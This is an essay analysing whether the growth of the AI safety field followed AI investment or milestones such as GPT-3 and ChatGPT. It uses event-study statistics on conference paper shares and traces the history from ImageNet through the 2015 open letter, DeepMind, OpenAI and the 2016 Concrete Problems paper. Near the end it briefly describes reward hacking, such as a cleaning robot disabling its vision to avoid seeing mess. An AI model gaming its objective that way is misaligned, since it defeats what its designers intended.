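Donations to AI safety don't automatically grow with investment in AI, so if they keep pace, donors have probably decided to give more. The main exception is a donor whose wealth is in technology shares. An AI boom could make that donor richer, and their giving could then rise without any change in their views on AI.

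Years when AI investment and AI milestones moved in opposite directions help to show whether AI safety grew with investment or in response to milestones. Corporate AI investment more than doubled in 2020 and rose another 63% in 2021, to $361 billion. It then fell for two years, to $201 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If safety simply followed investment, it should have grown quickly in 2021 and slowed or shrunk in 2023. If it responded to ChatGPT, its growth should have sped up in 2023 or soon after, despite the fall in investment.

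The number of AI safety papers barely rose in 2021 and jumped in 2024, which is consistent with a response to ChatGPT. Grants for AI safety fell in 2023, so their trend looks more like that of AI investment. But FTX's collapse accounts for most of that drop, so the drop is weak evidence that donors were following the market.

Neither AI investment nor ChatGPT explains the founding of new safety organizations well. Founders started far more technical safety organizations in 2021 than in 2020, as a boom in AI investment would predict. But the yearly number stayed above its 2021 level in 2022 and 2023, even though investment was falling. It also dipped in 2023, when it should have risen if ChatGPT had been motivating founders.

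## Statistical tests of whether milestones moved the field

To tell whether a milestone changed AI safety's growth, we need to estimate how the field would have grown without it. Researchers have used standard statistical methods for this kind of estimate to study how ChatGPT and later systems affected academic writing, software and mathematics. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI safety, but the same methods give a rough answer for safety papers, which have the most consistent yearly counts of any data series on the field.

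### The event-study equation

An event study compares a series around a dated event with the level that its earlier trend, or a comparison series, predicts. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, recommends it for estimating effects that change over time. For safety papers, the equation could be:

ln Sₜ = α + βt + γ ln Aₜ + Σₖ δₖDₖₜ + εₜ

Sₜ is the number of safety papers in year t, and Aₜ is the number of all AI papers that year. Dₖₜ equals 1 if year t is k years after the milestone and 0 otherwise, so each year near the milestone gets its own term. The natural logarithm, ln, turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.

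- α sets the starting level.
- β is the trend. A value of 0.1 means that safety papers grow about 10.5% a year on top of any growth they share with AI.
- γ controls for the size of AI. If it equals 1, safety papers grow in proportion to all AI papers.
- δₖ is the gap between the actual and expected number of papers k years after the milestone. A value of 0 means no gap, and 0.69 means twice as many papers as expected.
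- εₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as chance variation.

A short series has too few data points to estimate this many terms. One simplification is to set γ to 1, which turns the equation into one about safety's share of AI papers. Another is to give only a few years their own δ. Each δ absorbs whatever happened in its year, so only the other years help estimate the trend, and the estimate depends heavily on which years those are.

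The terms with negative k cover the years before the milestone. If the milestone caused the change and nobody saw it coming, these terms should be close to zero. Suppose instead that δ is 0.2 for the year before and 0.7 for the year after. The field would already have been 22% larger than expected in the year before the milestone. Some people may have anticipated the milestone, or something else may have started the growth. The equation can't distinguish these explanations, but it rules out an unexpected milestone as the cause of all the growth.

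When the main concern is that people anticipated an event, *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) suggests adding terms for the few periods just before it and using earlier periods as the baseline. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) also allows for anticipation, but only within a known window. AI milestones rarely have a known anticipation window, and the trend that made GPT-3 foreseeable went back to 2018.

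Early terms near zero are also weaker evidence than they look, because in a small or noisy dataset the margins of error before an event are so wide that they would include zero even if the field had reacted early. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) points out that researchers are often reassured when these margins include zero, and proposes a stricter test in which the data have to show that any early gap was small.

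An interrupted time series is similar to an event study but simpler. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) uses one with three terms, for the trend before a release, the immediate change at the release and the trend afterwards.

A milestone's main effect can be on the later trend. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, in preprints on the medical server medRxiv. The share of preprints with em dashes stayed around 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT's release, doubled in 2024, and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. The model showed a sharp change in slope but no immediate jump, so a test for a jump alone would have missed the effect.

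### How long each response should take

A test also needs a response lag for each series. The table gives plausible lags and shows when an effect of ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, should first appear.

| Series | Plausible lag | Reason | First effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to training programs | Up to 6 months | Applying takes hours, but programs accept applications only at certain times of year. | First half of 2023 |
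| Grants awarded | 6–18 months | Researchers have to write proposals, and funders have to assess them. | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| New organizations | 1–2 years | Founders have to leave their jobs and raise money. | Late 2023 to late 2024 |
| Conference papers | 12–19 months | The research takes six months to a year, and the conference is six or seven months after the deadline. | December 2023 to mid-2024 |
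| Doctorates | 5–8 years | Students wait for the next admission round, then study for four to six years. | Late 2027 to 2030 |

Only the lag between submission deadline and conference comes from published dates. The other lags are judgments, and someone who knows grantmaking or doctoral admissions well might change them by several months. Analysts should still set them before looking at the data.

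### A worked example with ChatGPT

In the conference survey, safety's share of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 0.71% in 2020 to 1.53% in 2023, or about 29% a year. At that rate it would have reached 1.97% in 2024, or about 175 papers. The conferences actually accepted 370 safety papers, a share of 4.15%, which is about 2.1 times the trend. The δ for 2024 is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.75.

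Most of the gap opened in that year. The actual share was 2.4 times the extrapolated 29% trend in 2025 and 2.5 times in 2026.

The answer depends on which years define the earlier trend:

| Years used for the trend | Growth in share per year | Predicted share in 2024 | Actual share divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 46% | 2.2% | 1.9 |
| 2020–2023 | 29% | 2.0% | 2.1 |
| 2021–2023 | 52% | 2.3% | 1.8 |
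| 2020–2022 | 16% | 1.3% | 3.2 |

This sensitivity is common. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) extended the pre-ChatGPT trend in mathematics preprints to 2026 and found 36.8% more preprints than the trend predicted. Starting the trend in 2020 instead of 2018 raised the excess to 62.1%. The problem is worse for a series with one point a year than for the monthly data used in that paper.

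The estimate of 2.1 is also uncertain because it rests on only 26 papers in 2020 and 101 in 2023. Chance variation in counts that small gives a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.9. This range assumes that the underlying growth rate would have stayed the same without ChatGPT, which is itself in doubt.

The ten-conference count by Silva and Oduro gives a similar result. Safety's share there grew about 45% a year from 2020 to 2023. At that rate it would have reached 2.2% in 2024, but it was 4.0%, about 1.85 times as high. The two counts overlap, so this isn't an independent test.

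### When the papers were due

The submission deadlines show which papers ChatGPT could have influenced. The 2023 dates come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers*, and the 2024 dates come from the same conferences' announcements the following year. The paper counts come from Silva and Oduro.

| Conference | Deadline | Time from ChatGPT's release | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 28, 2022 | 2 months before | 1,573 |
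| ICML 2023 | January 26, 2023 | 8 weeks after | 1,828 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 17, 2023 | 5½ months after | 3,218 |
| ICLR 2024 | September 28, 2023 | 10 months after | 2,260 |
| ICML 2024 | February 1, 2024 | 14 months after | 2,610 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 22, 2024 | Almost 18 months after | 4,034 |

Just over half of the 2023 papers were due no later than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most researchers to choose a new topic, do the work and write it up. Many of the NeurIPS papers must also have been under way before the release, so most 2023 papers probably began before ChatGPT could have influenced them. Even the earliest 2024 deadline came ten months after the release, which was enough time to start and finish a project.

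The division is imperfect because a fast group could have started a paper in December 2022 and submitted it to NeurIPS the following May. If many groups did this, the 2023 share already includes part of the response, and using it to set the trend makes the 2024 jump look too small. That is why the last row of the earlier table, which leaves 2023 out of the trend, gives 3.2 instead of 2.1.

Separate shares for the three conferences would help explain the 2023 rise. If ICLR and ICML had stayed on the 2020–2022 trend that year, they would have accepted about 38 safety papers between them. The other 63 would have been at NeurIPS, a share of about 2.0%. That would point to an early response to ChatGPT. If ICLR's share had risen as much as NeurIPS's, something other than ChatGPT was already increasing safety research in September 2022.

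### The same test for GPT-3

GPT-3 is easier to date against the conferences. The last deadline for 2020 papers was June 5, 2020, according to NeurIPS, about a week after OpenAI's researchers described the model, so no 2020 paper could have been a real response to it. The 2021 papers came after GPT-3, and researchers had 16 months to react before the first deadline for 2022 papers, which ICLR set at October 5, 2021.

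Safety's share fell slightly from 0.71% in 2020 to 0.66% in 2021, then rose to 0.96% in 2022, an average growth of 16% a year over the two years. Compared with a baseline of no change, GPT-3 had no visible effect in 2021. That baseline is more sensible than the earlier trend, which can be drawn only from 2019 and 2020. The share more than doubled between those years, so extending the trend would predict an implausible 1.5% for 2021.

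There could still have been a modest effect. With 26 papers in one year and 31 in the next, the counts are consistent with anything from a 44% fall in the underlying share to a 58% rise, so a 50% rise could easily have gone undetected. A jump like the one in 2024, when the share rose 2.7-fold, would have been hard to miss.

The flat share also applies only to these conferences. More technical safety organizations started in 2021, and posts on the Alignment Forum were increasing, so people already in the field may have reacted to GPT-3 while most university researchers did not.

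### AI ethics as a comparison series

Dividing the number of AI safety papers by all accepted papers adjusts for the growth of the conferences, but not for other changes that affect research on AI's harms. AI ethics papers are a closer comparison because they go through the same conferences and deadlines, and in Silva and Oduro's study the same language models classified both.

Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% of the total, so their share rose at most about 1.4-fold between 2023 and 2024. Safety's share rose 2.7-fold over the same period, about 1.9 times that maximum.

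The comparison is fair only if safety and ethics would have kept their earlier paths without ChatGPT. Those paths were not parallel, since safety's share had already tripled between 2020 and 2023 while that of ethics changed little. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that terms before an event should be zero if two groups would have moved in parallel, and here those terms would not be zero. A fair test has to give each topic its own trend and measure whether safety departed further from its trend than ethics did.

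ChatGPT also affected both safety and ethics research. A chatbot used by millions of people created new bias and privacy problems for ethics researchers to study. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compared two groups of authors who could both use ChatGPT, so its method could estimate how differently the groups changed but not how ChatGPT affected either one. Comparing safety with ethics likewise shows only how much more safety gained, which understates ChatGPT's full effect on safety if ethics gained too.

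If people moved from ethics to safety, the comparison would exaggerate the effect, because each move would lower one series and raise the other. About 83% of the collaborations Roytburg and Miller mapped stayed within one of the two fields, which suggests that few people switch. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords.

The rules for sorting papers could matter more than any of this. Silva and Oduro count robustness research on image-recognition systems as reliability, but robustness research on language models as safety. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would move from reliability to safety without becoming any more worried about AI, while one who switched from studying bias in hiring software to studying bias in chatbots would normally stay in ethics. ChatGPT probably encouraged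 both switches, but only the first raises safety's share. Counting safety and reliability papers together would show how much of the jump came from such relabeling.

A better comparison might combine several topics. Nee and colleagues built such a comparison, called a synthetic control, for mathematics. They weighted 18 other sections of the preprint server arXiv so that the mix closely matched mathematics through 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics had 47,127 entries, compared with 42,113 for the weighted mix, an excess of 11.9%. That is much smaller than the 36.8% excess over mathematics' own trend, partly because other sections were also growing quickly. For AI safety, the mix could include other machine learning topics, such as computer vision or robotics.

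Some studies of ChatGPT have a comparison group without access to it. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes research that compared Italy, during its ban on ChatGPT, with France and Austria. AI safety has no such group, because researchers everywhere could read about ChatGPT and they send papers to the same conferences.

### Why the jump isn't proof

The conference series has only eight yearly points, and the last one does not include NeurIPS. A model with a trend and separate terms for 2024, 2025 and 2026 leaves five points to estimate the trend, one of them based on nine papers, and no statistical method can make up for having so little data.

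Several important events also happened close together:

- FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which removed a large funder.
- OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month.
- Meta released LLaMA, a language model that outside researchers could study directly, in February 2023.
- OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in mid-March 2023.

Researchers had seen all four milestones by September 2023, when the first papers for 2024 conferences were due, so yearly data can't be used to tell which of them mattered. Of the six conferences in the table of deadlines, only ICML 2023 had a deadline between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it came too soon after ChatGPT for researchers to respond. LLaMA is a serious alternative explanation for part of the jump, because interpretability research needs access to a model's internals, which LLaMA provides and ChatGPT doesn't.

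Daily data can separate the effects of events that happen close together. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) measured a rise in contributions after LLaMA's release. To check whether GPT-4 could be responsible, the study repeated the analysis on data ending the day before GPT-4 came out, and the effect was smaller but still clear. It also found that major conference deadlines didn't coincide with the rise. This approach works for software contributions, which can respond within days, but not for conference papers.

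The overlap is a bigger problem for grants, because FTX's collapse probably reduced giving while ChatGPT's release probably increased it. If yearly giving fell by $30 million, the collapse might have removed $35 million while ChatGPT attracted $5 million, or the collapse might have removed $60 million while ChatGPT attracted $30 million. The total is the same either way, so flat or falling giving doesn't show that donors ignored ChatGPT.

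In a LessWrong post, Ofer noted that NeurIPS 2020 was the first NeurIPS to require authors to discuss the ethical aspects and societal consequences of their work. The rule may have nudged some researchers toward safety or ethics in the same months that they were learning about GPT-3.

Choosing milestones in hindsight creates a different problem. ChatGPT is on most lists of milestones partly because so much happened after it, and selecting milestones for their consequences makes a test more likely to show an effect. Flexible lags make this worse. If a response can appear in either of the two calendar years after a milestone, six of the seven year-to-year changes in the conference series count as following GPT-3, ChatGPT or the first reasoning models.

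Testing many series also produces false alarms. The headline study examined 175 features of writing around two release dates, which required 350 models. At the usual 5% threshold, 350 tests would produce about 17 false alarms even if nothing had happened. Testing several milestones against applications, grants, foundings and papers is likely to produce a few too.

An event study can also miss the influence of AI progress that people expected. If researchers and funders concluded from GPT-3 that something like ChatGPT was coming, they would have responded before November 2022, raising the earlier trend and shrinking the estimated effect of ChatGPT. The δ for ChatGPT measures only the response to what was new or surprising about it, including the public attention, so it can be small even if AI progress drives the whole field.

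### Placebo dates and lists fixed in advance

One remedy is to repeat the test on dates when nothing relevant happened. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) did this for a change to criminal procedure in Uruguay, rerunning the analysis around false start dates. If false dates often produce effects as large as the one at the real date, the result at the real date is weak evidence that the event changed anything.

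Nee and colleagues ran a similar test for mathematics, pretending that the unusual period had begun in January of 2023, 2024 or 2025. They found gaps of 1.1%, 1.9% and −6.6%, compared with 11.9% in 2026. They also repeated the analysis treating other sections of arXiv as the unusual one. Among the 15 sections with a good enough fit, mathematics had the largest break relative to its earlier errors, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

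For AI safety, the simplest placebo test compares the growth in safety's share in every year:

| Year | Change in safety's share from the year before |
|---|---|
| 2020 | +113% |
| 2021 | −6% |
| 2022 | +45% |
| 2023 | +59% |
| 2024 | +172% |
| 2025 | +46% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | +37% |

The 2024 rise is the largest of the seven yearly changes, as expected if ChatGPT mattered. But 2024 had a one-in-seven chance (14%) of ranking first even if ChatGPT had no effect, and with only seven changes, this test can't produce a smaller probability, however big the jump. The share also more than doubled in 2020, before GPT-3 could have had any effect, so a sharp rise alone doesn't show that a milestone caused it. However, the 2020 rise was from 9 papers to 26, small enough for chance to explain much of it, whereas the 2024 rise was from 101 to 370.

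Monthly counts of safety preprints since 2019 would make the placebo test much stronger, because they would give more than 90 data points instead of eight and avoid most of the delay from conference review. Running the same test on dozens of other machine learning topics would show how often a topic's share nearly triples in a year. If many topics related to language models had similar jumps in 2024, the jump in safety's share would look less like a response to danger and more like part of a general shift toward research on language models.

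Fixing the list of milestones in advance guards against hindsight bias. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* preregistered ChatGPT's release as its breakpoint, so its authors couldn't later move the date to match a bend in the curve. For AI safety, someone other than the analyst could compile the list from what experts called important at the time, including results that had no visible effect. Before seeing any counts, the analyst would then set the lag for each series and decide how large a rise would qualify as a response.

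Anyone who might list past milestones already knows roughly when the field grew, so the choice can't be fully blind to that growth. A researcher could avoid this problem for future conferences by publishing the milestones of 2026 now, along with the share of safety papers expected in 2027 and 2028 if growth simply continues, and later comparing the forecast with the accepted papers.

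## From image recognition to the 2015 open letter

The conference paper counts begin in 2019, too late for a statistical test of the field's first clear growth, when spending doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. The evidence for those years is mostly the order of events and what the people involved wrote or said at the time. *Timeline of AI safety* gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
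| October 2012 | A neural network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. |
| July 2013 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opens in Cambridge. |
| December 2013 | DeepMind publishes its first Atari results. |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to set up an ethics board. |
| March–May 2014 | The Future of Life Institute opens. |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
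| January 2–5, 2015 | AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico. |
| January 11, 2015 | The Future of Life Institute announces the open letter. |
| January 15, 2015 | The institute announces Elon Musk's gift of $10 million. |
| February 2015 | The journal *Nature* publishes a fuller Atari paper. |
| July 2015 | The institute announces its first grants. |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding. |

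The letter came 27 months after the ImageNet result, 13 months after the first Atari paper and about six months after *Superintelligence*. Each gap is long enough for people to react and arrange a conference, so the dates alone can't establish a cause, though they do rule some out. The Future of Life Institute opened before Bostrom's book came out, so the book's success can't explain the institute's founding, but Bostrom's earlier papers might. The *Nature* paper came too late to influence either the letter or Musk's gift.

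### Ideas before deep learning

The worry about machines more intelligent than people is much older than deep learning. In the 1960s I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000, under another name, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) followed in 2005.

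Bostrom also chose his subject early. According to Khatchadourian's magazine profile *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), he wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s. Around 2009, about three years before the ImageNet result and four before the Atari paper, he was working on a broad book about existential risks, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The chapter on AI grew until he moved it into its own file, which became *Superintelligence*.

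An argument, rather than an AI system, also persuaded Tallinn, one of the field's main early funders. He told the story in a talk at the Puerto Rico conference. In 2007 or 2008 he came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. They talked for four hours in a California café in March 2009, and Tallinn left convinced that Yudkowsky's case for expecting a bad outcome by default deserved serious attention. In early 2011 he introduced himself to Demis Hassabis at a conference, and he later invested in DeepMind and joined its board. That summer he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who went on to found CSER with him and the astronomer Martin Rees. His relationships with Hassabis and Price both began more than a year before the ImageNet result.

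Tallinn recalled that almost no influential people had paid attention to the argument, apart from Peter Thiel, then MIRI's largest donor. He blamed the field's lack of reputation, and thought CSER had largely fixed this with Cambridge's name and a distinguished advisory board. If he was right, some of the growth after 2012 came from respectability that he and others had started building before deep learning took off.

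People who worried about AI also helped to build DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had won a C$10,000 prize from MIRI under its former name. Tallinn and Luke Nosek, who represented the investment firm Founders Fund, promoted safety concerns inside DeepMind. Some of the safety field's supporters had helped pay for the Atari result, so it would be wrong to test the result's effect as if it were a shock that came entirely from outside the field.

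### What changed between 2009 and 2015

AI researchers had already examined these ideas and seen no urgency, which is a large problem for the case that ideas led the growth. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and then president of the main professional association for AI, organized a panel on AI's long-term future. Its members met at Asilomar in California and discussed Good's argument, among other things. Most were skeptical, and they concluded that near-term concerns deserved more attention. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the attitude had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

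Six years later, Selman and Horvitz were both on the organizing committee for the Puerto Rico conference. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk there, Selman described a change in sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". His main explanation was that "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that assumed the system would be given a description of its surroundings. Once systems could see and hear for themselves, many of those methods became useful. Selman also listed deep learning, data gathered from large numbers of people, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He noted that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning and that many had moved away from neural networks.

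This is unusually good evidence for the effect of capability progress because Selman was at both meetings, gave his explanation before the open letter came out, and named a specific kind of progress. He doesn't mention Bostrom's book in his slides.

Still, more than AI had changed between the meetings. By 2015 the field had CSER, a best-selling book and Tallinn's money, which helped pay for the conference. The meeting was also private, so its organizers could choose whom to invite, though they didn't invite only allies. Max Tegmark, the physicist who hosted it, told Khatchadourian later in 2015 that "these are not people who are usually in the same room".

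Stuart Russell of Berkeley took the ideas seriously before the breakthroughs in deep learning. The 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig of Google, cited Yudkowsky and discussed "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe for people. In May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence*, Russell and Tegmark wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior alien civilization sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and wrote that humanity was responding to AI more or less as if it had replied, "OK, call us when you get here" (quoted in University of Georgia, *Newsletter 2015*, 2015).

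By 2015 Russell was also pointing to recent progress. "Pretty much everyone sees examples of progress they just didn't expect," he told Khatchadourian, citing a four-legged robot that regained its balance after a kick. But his main argument for acting early was that nobody can predict breakthroughs. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That argument would justify safety research even when progress is slow, though fast progress probably made it easier for Russell to persuade colleagues.

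### Image recognition as a cause

Neither Selman's slides nor the open letter names the 2012 ImageNet contest, though its result is an obvious candidate for the cause if better machine perception changed researchers' minds. Both refer more generally to machines that recognize images and speech, as does Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, attributed the timing of the conference and letter to the rapid gains that deep learning and related methods had brought on problems where progress had been very slow.

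Khatchadourian dated the improvement in deep learning from 2010, when cheap video-game processors and large collections of data became widely available. In October 2014, shortly before the Puerto Rico conference, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that computers would need at least twenty more years to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "People shopping at an outdoor market." Poggio, who attended the conference, was unimpressed and argued that the system didn't understand the images.

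Researchers' attitudes therefore seem to have changed after several years of progress, of which ImageNet is the best-known example. Even if deep learning was essential to the growth of AI safety, the field might not have started growing faster in October 2012, because different researchers noticed the progress at different times.

### What investors saw at DeepMind

The public learned little from Google's purchase. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a news report from January 27, estimated the price at $400 million to $500 million and noted that a Google spokeswoman declined to comment further. DeepMind's website had only one page. Specialists, however, could read the Atari paper, and Khatchadourian wrote that many people in AI saw its importance at once.

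DeepMind's investors could see more, and sometimes sooner. Over lunch, Hassabis showed Tallinn a video of the company's program playing Breakout, a game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. The program had learned to win by sending the ball behind the wall. Tallinn marveled, but also thought he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin". He didn't give a date for the lunch, but he had accepted the argument about AI risk in 2009, so the video can't have brought him into the field. It did give him a vivid example to use with other people, including his audience in Puerto Rico.

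DeepMind seems to have had a larger effect on Musk, who had invested in the company before Google bought it. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reported a television interview from June 17, 2014, in which Musk said he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make money, and warned of an outcome like the *Terminator* films. *Superintelligence* came out shortly afterward, so the published book can't have started his concern, though it may have strengthened it. In August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

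That November, Musk posted a comment on the website Edge that later disappeared. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves his claim that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast AI was improving. He expected a risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Dataconomy also quotes him as writing in the comment that he had "never raised this issue until recent months."

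In April 2026, Musk dated his concern earlier, telling a California jury that by 2015 he had worried about AI for years, KEYT reported. Both statements could be true, because he could have worried privately before speaking publicly. But he was testifying in his own lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, and an early concern for humanity helped his case. The 2014 comment, in which he stressed the speed of progress and his inside view of it, is better evidence of what he was thinking before the conference.

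To buy DeepMind, Google also had to promise that it would never use the company's work for espionage or defense, and that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to human-level AI. The founders and investors had concerns about safety before the Atari paper, but Google's interest gave them bargaining power. The paper may have played little part in the sale, because Google bought the company only weeks after the paper appeared, and a deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars usually takes longer to negotiate.

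A small, informed group with influence well beyond its size thus responded to progress that most people hadn't noticed. Tallinn helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, and Musk paid for the research grants that came out of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), DeepMind's three founders were on the eleven-member organizing committee. But Selman and Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the change to progress that anyone in AI could read about. Some of that progress was already in ordinary products. CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) noted that deep learning had improved speech recognition on Android phones.

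### The letter and the grants

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, lists "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering, and states that this progress makes it timely to study how to maximize AI's benefit to society. Capability progress may have prompted the letter, but the list doesn't include games, such as DeepMind's Atari result, even though all three of DeepMind's founders signed.

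At least one of the open letter's writers seems to have been sincere about the reason it gave. Selman helped write the letter, as Ju (2015) reported in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, and he had given the same reason in his talk. The letter's praise for the field's successes is little evidence of sincerity by itself, because writers who wanted AI researchers to sign would probably have included it whatever their motives were.

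More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by January 11, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. These signatures are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe because the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed even though he called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Geoffrey Hinton, a leading figure in deep learning, also signed, and told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected true AI no sooner than 2070.

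Pressenza reports that most of the researchers in Puerto Rico guessed human-level AI would arrive before 2060, which left up to 45 years. It argues that research should start anyway because the necessary safety work might take decades. The researchers who supported the letter may have begun to see the problem as realistic without thinking it was close, while Musk was worried about the next five or ten years.

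Musk's gift came within days after the conference. In the announcement reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important, and added, "I agree with them". He had been warning about AI in public for at least seven months, so his concern predated the letter. The letter may have persuaded him that respected researchers would put the money to use.

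By March 2015 the Future of Life Institute had received about 300 applications asking for a total of $100 million, ten times Musk's gift, according to *AI Risk*, a set of slides by Krakovna, one of the institute's founders. Few researchers could have developed a new interest in AI safety in two months, so many must have already had suitable ideas or presented existing work to fit the call. In July the institute funded 37 teams, whose projects ranged from verifying the mathematical properties of AI systems to MIRI's work on aligning superintelligence with human interests. FHI and CSER shared a £1 million grant, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

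The number of applications is therefore better evidence of the effect of money than of the effect of any milestone. Capability progress probably contributed earlier, by making leading researchers willing to sign the letter and Musk willing to pay.

### OpenAI and Google's lead

OpenAI grew out of both concern about AI risk and progress in AI capabilities. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and Musk announced OpenAI that December. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had been on the team that won ImageNet in 2012, attended the Puerto Rico conference, and signed the open letter.

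In 2026 Musk testified that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI that might be sentient (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He also said that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. The story about Page relies on Musk's memory and served his lawsuit. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that evidence submitted before the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would.

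On this account, the DeepMind purchase mattered more to OpenAI than the Atari games did, because it gave one of the strongest research groups to a company Musk already distrusted. The founders responded to who controlled the technology as well as to what it could do.

OpenAI added little to AI safety at first. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI had between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time safety researchers a year after it was announced. Most of OpenAI's work went into making AI more capable, and it later produced two more milestones, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Worry about AI had helped to create OpenAI, as it had earlier helped to fund DeepMind.

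### Before language models, after deep learning

The growth of 2015 and 2016 began about three years before the line of language models that led to GPT-3, so those models can't have caused it. The growth came after deep learning, and only the ideas, the two founding institutes and a few committed donors were there earlier. Much of the new money in 2016 went to university and company researchers, whose profession's own panel had considered the same arguments in 2009 and seen no need to hurry.

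## AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT: what came before and after each

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, eight months after the Future of Life Institute made its first research grants and three months after OpenAI was founded. Safety work that appeared that summer may have been a response to the match or a continuation of work begun in 2015. GPT-3 and ChatGPT raise the same difficulty. Distinguishing a response from a continuation requires checking what people were already doing before each milestone, what they started in the next 18 months, and what reasons they gave.

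### The safety paper that followed AlphaGo

Three months after the match, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended, harmful behavior caused by poor design. The paper describes five problems that researchers could already study with experiments. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

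The paper opens by citing rapid progress in computer vision, video games, autonomous vehicles and Go. It also says accidents were becoming more important because of the promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. AlphaGo had used this method, so the paper could be read as a response to the match.

But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had older origins. Two of its six authors had already written informal posts about AI safety, one of them in June 2015, and those posts inspired parts of the paper. Paul Christiano, who was already well known in the field, did much of his share of the work on a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisors of the foundation in a post with the same title (Karnofsky, 2016).

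Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the two lead authors, began the paper while they worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Amodei spent about a year there before leaving for OpenAI around July 2016, so the work could have started as early as mid-2015. Both later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In a conversation Anthropic published among its co-founders, one of the co-founders recalled talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for the paper, and called it almost a political project. The aim was to get credible people at several institutions to agree that the subject was worth taking seriously. Three months is very little time for all those conversations and a long technical review, although the co-founders were recalling events from years before.

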